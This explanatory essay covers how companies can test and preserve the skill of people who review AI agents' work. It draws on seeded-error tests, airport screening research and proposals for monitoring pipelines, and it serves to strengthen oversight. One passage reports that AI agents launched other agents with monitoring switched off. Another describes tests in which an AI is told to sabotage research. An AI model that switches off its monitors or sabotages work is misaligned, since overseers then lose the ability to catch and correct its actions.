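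This argument is weaker for someone reviewing an agent, because a reviewer's own judgement matters every time the agent makes a mistake, while the doctor's unaided skill matters mainly when the AI is unavailable. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 50%, the share of mistakes that get through rises from 40% to 50%. The agent would have to make a fifth fewer mistakes to cancel this out.

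Agents may well improve by more than that, in which case customers would still be better off. But a company shouldn't assume so, because the agent's remaining faults could be more serious or harder to recognise, and reviewers get less practice at finding faults when there are fewer of them.

### A study that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. This design works well for temporary effects. But if using AI causes a lasting loss of skill, people who start with AI will carry that loss into the period without it, and the comparison will understate the harm. Separate groups would be better for measuring lasting loss.

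Researchers could randomly assign engineers at several companies to one of three groups for a year. The first group would only review agents' work, the second would also do some programming by hand each week, and the third would program by hand and review colleagues' code. At the start and every few months, all the engineers would take a supervised test without AI. They would judge finished changes containing known faults and do some programming, so that the researchers could see whether reviewing and programming skills declined together.

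The groups should include both experienced engineers and beginners. A fall in the experienced engineers' scores would point to lost skill. If beginners who supervise agents improved more slowly than beginners who program by hand, that would suggest they were failing to acquire the skill in the first place. Giving everyone enough time to study the background before each test would keep researchers from mistaking unfamiliarity with the work for lost skill. Testing people again after a few weeks without agents would help show whether any decline came only from habit.

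To detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, the study would need about 384 judgements of faulty changes per group if all the judgements were independent. They aren't, because some reviewers are consistently better than others. If each reviewer judged 20 faulty changes and judgements by the same reviewer were moderately correlated (ρ = 0.1), the study would need about 56 reviewers per group. Fan recommends planning for effects much smaller than those in the published trials, and detecting such small effects would take thousands of participants.

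If the engineers who only reviewed got worse at finding faults and those who also programmed did not, Bainbridge's argument would apply to reviewers. If both groups forgot how to write code but found as many faults as before, companies could stop worrying about the loss of coding skill. The researchers should also count the faults that reached customers, since reviewers could lose some skill while the agents improved enough to make up for it.

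## How can reviewers be tested and kept in practice?

A company can test whether its reviewers still catch faults by planting known faults in their queue and counting how many they find.

### Planting a fault

Suppose a company wants to test the people who review its agents' login fixes. An engineer outside the review team takes a correct change an agent wrote and deletes the check for a missing password field. Software puts the altered change in the normal queue at a random time, under the agent's name, and records whether the reviewer rejects it.

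Deletions make good tests because they are easy to overlook. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but a company that tests them only by inserting bad code won't learn how well they notice missing code.

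The planted faults should also vary in difficulty. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every AI system caught more of the blatant planted errors than the subtle ones. A company that planted only obvious faults would overestimate how many faults its reviewers catch.

Someone has to check planted errors before using them to test reviewers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined 40 of its planted errors by hand and found that 33 were real errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. A reviewer who rejected all the real errors and nothing else would have scored 82.5%.

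The test also needs to include some changes that a second person has carefully confirmed are sound, so that the company can measure false alarms.

Seeded errors must never reach customers. Software can keep the altered change on a separate copy of the code that nobody can merge, so approving it only records a miss. It can then tell the reviewer the result and send the original change for normal review. The company must also leave seeded errors out of its estimate of how often agents fail. If 12 of 400 reviewed changes are seeded and 2% of the others are faulty, counting all 400 would give a fault rate of about 5%.

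Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest testing agents in a similar way. For example, someone could delete a file, then ask the agent to summarise it and see whether it admits that it can't.

### How many seeded errors does it take?

Twenty seeded errors measure a reviewer's catch rate only roughly, and more tests narrow the range slowly.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
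|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

Twenty tests are also too few to compare reviewers. Two reviewers who both catch 60% of faults in the long run would differ by at least three faults caught about 40% of the time.

Airports that test their baggage screeners this way typically add a fake weapon to 1–4% of X-ray images. If 3% of a company's 400 weekly reviews were seeded errors, its reviewers would see 12 a week and spend two hours on them, at ten minutes each. The team would complete 100 tests in about eight weeks. If it had four reviewers, each would take about eight months to complete 100.

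Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, worked out how many tests airport screeners need. They analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. Each screener needed about 100 tests for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7.

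Reliability grows with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the original reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the original number. If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, then 20 tests (k = 0.2) give about 0.32, so roughly two-thirds of the variation in scores would be due to luck. The figures for code reviewers would differ if skill varies more or less among them than among screeners.

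Buser and colleagues cite advice that a score should have a reliability of at least 0.8 before it has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that reliability took an average of 214 tests per screener. Few software teams could run that many, so they should use seeded errors mainly to measure the whole team.

Punishing low scorers could also backfire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well instead of reviewing well. They suggest responding to a missed canary with a break, a change of task or retraining.

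### Do the scores predict real performance?

The airport study compared screeners' scores on projected threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item, which for a typical screener would mean finding about 85% of items instead of 79%.

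This is good evidence that planted threats can separate stronger from weaker screeners, although it comes from one airport. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so someone who scores 90% on projected threats may catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

Scores at the airport also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. By the end, so many had high scores that it took 189 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7, compared with 93 at the start. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. A company should do the same with its seeded errors.

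Some projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners could learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. A code reviewer could similarly learn to spot a seeded error by its unusual style or a missing entry in the agent's log. Real agent errors that reviewers once missed would be more convincing than invented ones.

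### When people expect a test

Pistillo and colleagues note that tests with planted flaws probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. They cite US clinical laboratories, which face sanctions unless they process, alongside patients' samples, test samples whose known results are withheld from them. In 1985 Hansen, Caudill and Boone concluded that drug-testing laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests, after finding high error rates at 13 laboratories that had received test samples disguised as patients' samples.

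This objection is strongest when tests are occasional or easy to recognise. If reviewers know that about 3% of their queue is always test items but can't tell which ones, they have a reason to read everything carefully. That care is then part of their normal work, and the score measures it fairly. The extra care may disappear if the company stops testing.

Seeding also makes faults seem more common than they are. If one change in 10,000 has a serious fault and 3% of the queue is seeded, reviewers will see about 300 planted faults for every real one. This may help them catch faults, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Airports insert images of fake threats into X-ray scans partly for that reason. But a catch rate measured this way applies only to reviewers whose queues are seeded.

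Feedback can also mislead reviewers. When an airport screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If it wasn't, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, a code reviewer who rejects a change and learns that it wasn't seeded might drop a correct objection, so the company should treat every such rejection as a possible real fault until someone has investigated it.

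Tests are useful only if someone acts on them. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover staff through its own checkpoints. GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016) reports that TSA found the results of one of its testing programmes unreliable and probably too favourable. TSA later set up a process for fixing the weaknesses that covert tests revealed. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) found that, three years after the process began, TSA had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses inspectors had submitted.

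### Testing monitors and people together

People at AI companies see little of the agents' activity beyond what monitors flag, so Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout that activity and measuring the share that neither the monitors nor the people catch. They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to build a reporting standard from such measures.

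Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. Its monitors flag 70, a filter passes 50 of those on to people, and people recognise 40. The overall miss rate is 60%, but people caught 80% of the flaws they saw. The monitors and the filter had already lost half of the original 100. If the company published only the 60%, outsiders couldn't tell which step needed work, so it should record the losses at each step.

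The human step would be slow to measure at Anthropic, where people read about 50 trajectories a week. If 3% of those were seeded, collecting 100 tests would take more than a year. Raising the share to 20% would cut this to ten weeks but use ten of the 50 weekly readings. The company would also have to place some flaws directly in the human queue, because the filter removes nearly everything before people see it.

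The other proposed measure is the total time from an agent's action, through the flag and the human review, to a remedy. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a sudden increase in this time could signal to a government that an incident has overwhelmed a company's reviewers. They would separately report flags that AI agents resolve without a person, since including those could make the average time look much shorter.

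A short average time can also be misleading if the monitors miss a lot, because actions that nobody flags never enter the average. The company can use seeded flaws to include misses too, by measuring time from when it plants each flaw and reporting the share still undetected after a day or a week.

Some of the most important reviews are of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flawed agent recommendations and counting how many the responsible people overrule. This would test whether approval involves any real judgement, but five such decisions a year are too few to measure a senior manager's catch rate precisely.

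*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research and measures how often its oversight catches the attempt. The tests would run in an isolated copy of the company's systems, which prevents damage but makes them less realistic. The paper also proposes counting defects in real work and comparing the rates under different levels of oversight. This avoids artificial faults, but the comparison could mislead if the riskiest work gets the closest review, because that work might have the most defects even if the review helped.

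### Shorter sessions and rotation

Companies also need ways to keep reviewers alert. The best evidence on session length comes from airports, where European rules require screeners to take a break or do another task after 20 minutes of watching X-ray images.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report a four-month test at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners to work for up to 60 minutes or the usual 20. In the long sessions, screeners caught a steady share of projected threats when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, they sped up and caught fewer threats as the session went on. The researchers suggest that regulators consider allowing sessions of 30 or 40 minutes.

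The trial provides weaker evidence about a full hour, because screeners in the longer sessions could stop when they felt tired and averaged only 35 minutes. In an earlier simulated task, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline in performance over 60 minutes, whether or not screeners took ten-minute breaks. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress, which is reason enough to offer breaks.

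Workload appears to matter more than session length. In another airport study described in the 2023 paper, screeners who examined more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of projected threats at first and 87% after 30 minutes. Slower screeners showed no such drop. This supports limiting each code reviewer's workload instead of relying on breaks to offset an excessive load. But screeners make a decision every few seconds, while a code reviewer may spend ten minutes on one change, so the same time limits may not apply to code review.

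Airport screeners rotate between positions, but these trials compared session lengths, so they don't show whether rotation itself helps. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving reviewers between tasks, including between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and splitting long jobs into shifts. They report no trial of either idea. In software, a reviewer who takes over has to learn what the agent has been doing, so rotation probably works better between separate pull requests than halfway through a long run.

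### Judging first and pausing

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may simply accept it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view beforehand. For the login fix, a reviewer could write that the page must reject an empty password and a missing password field, then open the agent's change and check both cases.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, people using these designs were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

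The experiment is encouraging, but its task, choosing an ingredient, is much easier than judging a large code change. In Anthropic's trial with data analysts, people who already had a view often switched to the agent's. Reviewers may therefore benefit most from writing down specific requirements they can check, not just a preference that the agent can argue against.

Pauses before approval have a similar purpose. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers a question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption their approval rests on. They don't report how well this works with agents. A 30-second pause before each of 50 approval prompts would take 25 minutes a day, and people would probably spend most of it doing something else. Pausing only before the two or three commands that nobody can undo would take very little time.

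### Regular unaided work

Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, so that they keep the knowledge they need to judge it. An engineer could spend half a day each week fixing bugs by hand.

They propose this but report no measured effect. It is plausible, given the evidence that people learn less when AI does the work and that pilots with more practice flying by hand do it more precisely. But writing code by hand might preserve coding skill without making reviewers better at finding an agent's faults.

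Reviewers could also practise judging changes without an AI monitor's flags. The company could randomly hide the flags on some seeded errors and compare catch rates with and without them. A widening gap over several months would suggest that reviewers were relying more on the monitor. For safety, the software should restore the flags before anyone merges a real change.

### Improve human review or rely on it less?

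Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should give the needs of people overseeing agents as much weight as the agents' capabilities. They say companies tell users to check the agent's work but give them few ways to do it well. They want developers to change when and how agents ask for attention, and employers to provide training, breaks and enough time. They would also separate reviewers from people who benefit when work is approved, and remove targets that reward sheer output.

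They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and the user has to keep track of a changing plan. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because tired reviewers may not read them closely and a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

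Even if all of this works, a critic could argue that the effort is better spent on automated checks and tighter limits on what agents can do. An agent with no access to customer data can't leak it, even when the reviewer is tired. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Tripling their catch rate would have stopped 12 more, while halving the classifier's misses would have kept 58 from getting through.

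Automated checks can fail too. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have started other agents with monitoring switched off. Strict permissions are harder to get around, but they also block useful work, and someone has to decide which permissions a task needs. Neither approach shows whether a login fix belongs on one page or in the code that every login route shares.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks and limits on agents, so they and the critic disagree mostly about priorities. The critic has the better case wherever a company can state a rule in advance, such as forbidding an agent to delete a live database. Such a rule costs little and works as well on the thousandth task as on the first. Better conditions for reviewers matter most for work that no rule covers. For that work, a company can use seeded errors to test whether a change in conditions improves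 the catch rate before paying to make the change everywhere.
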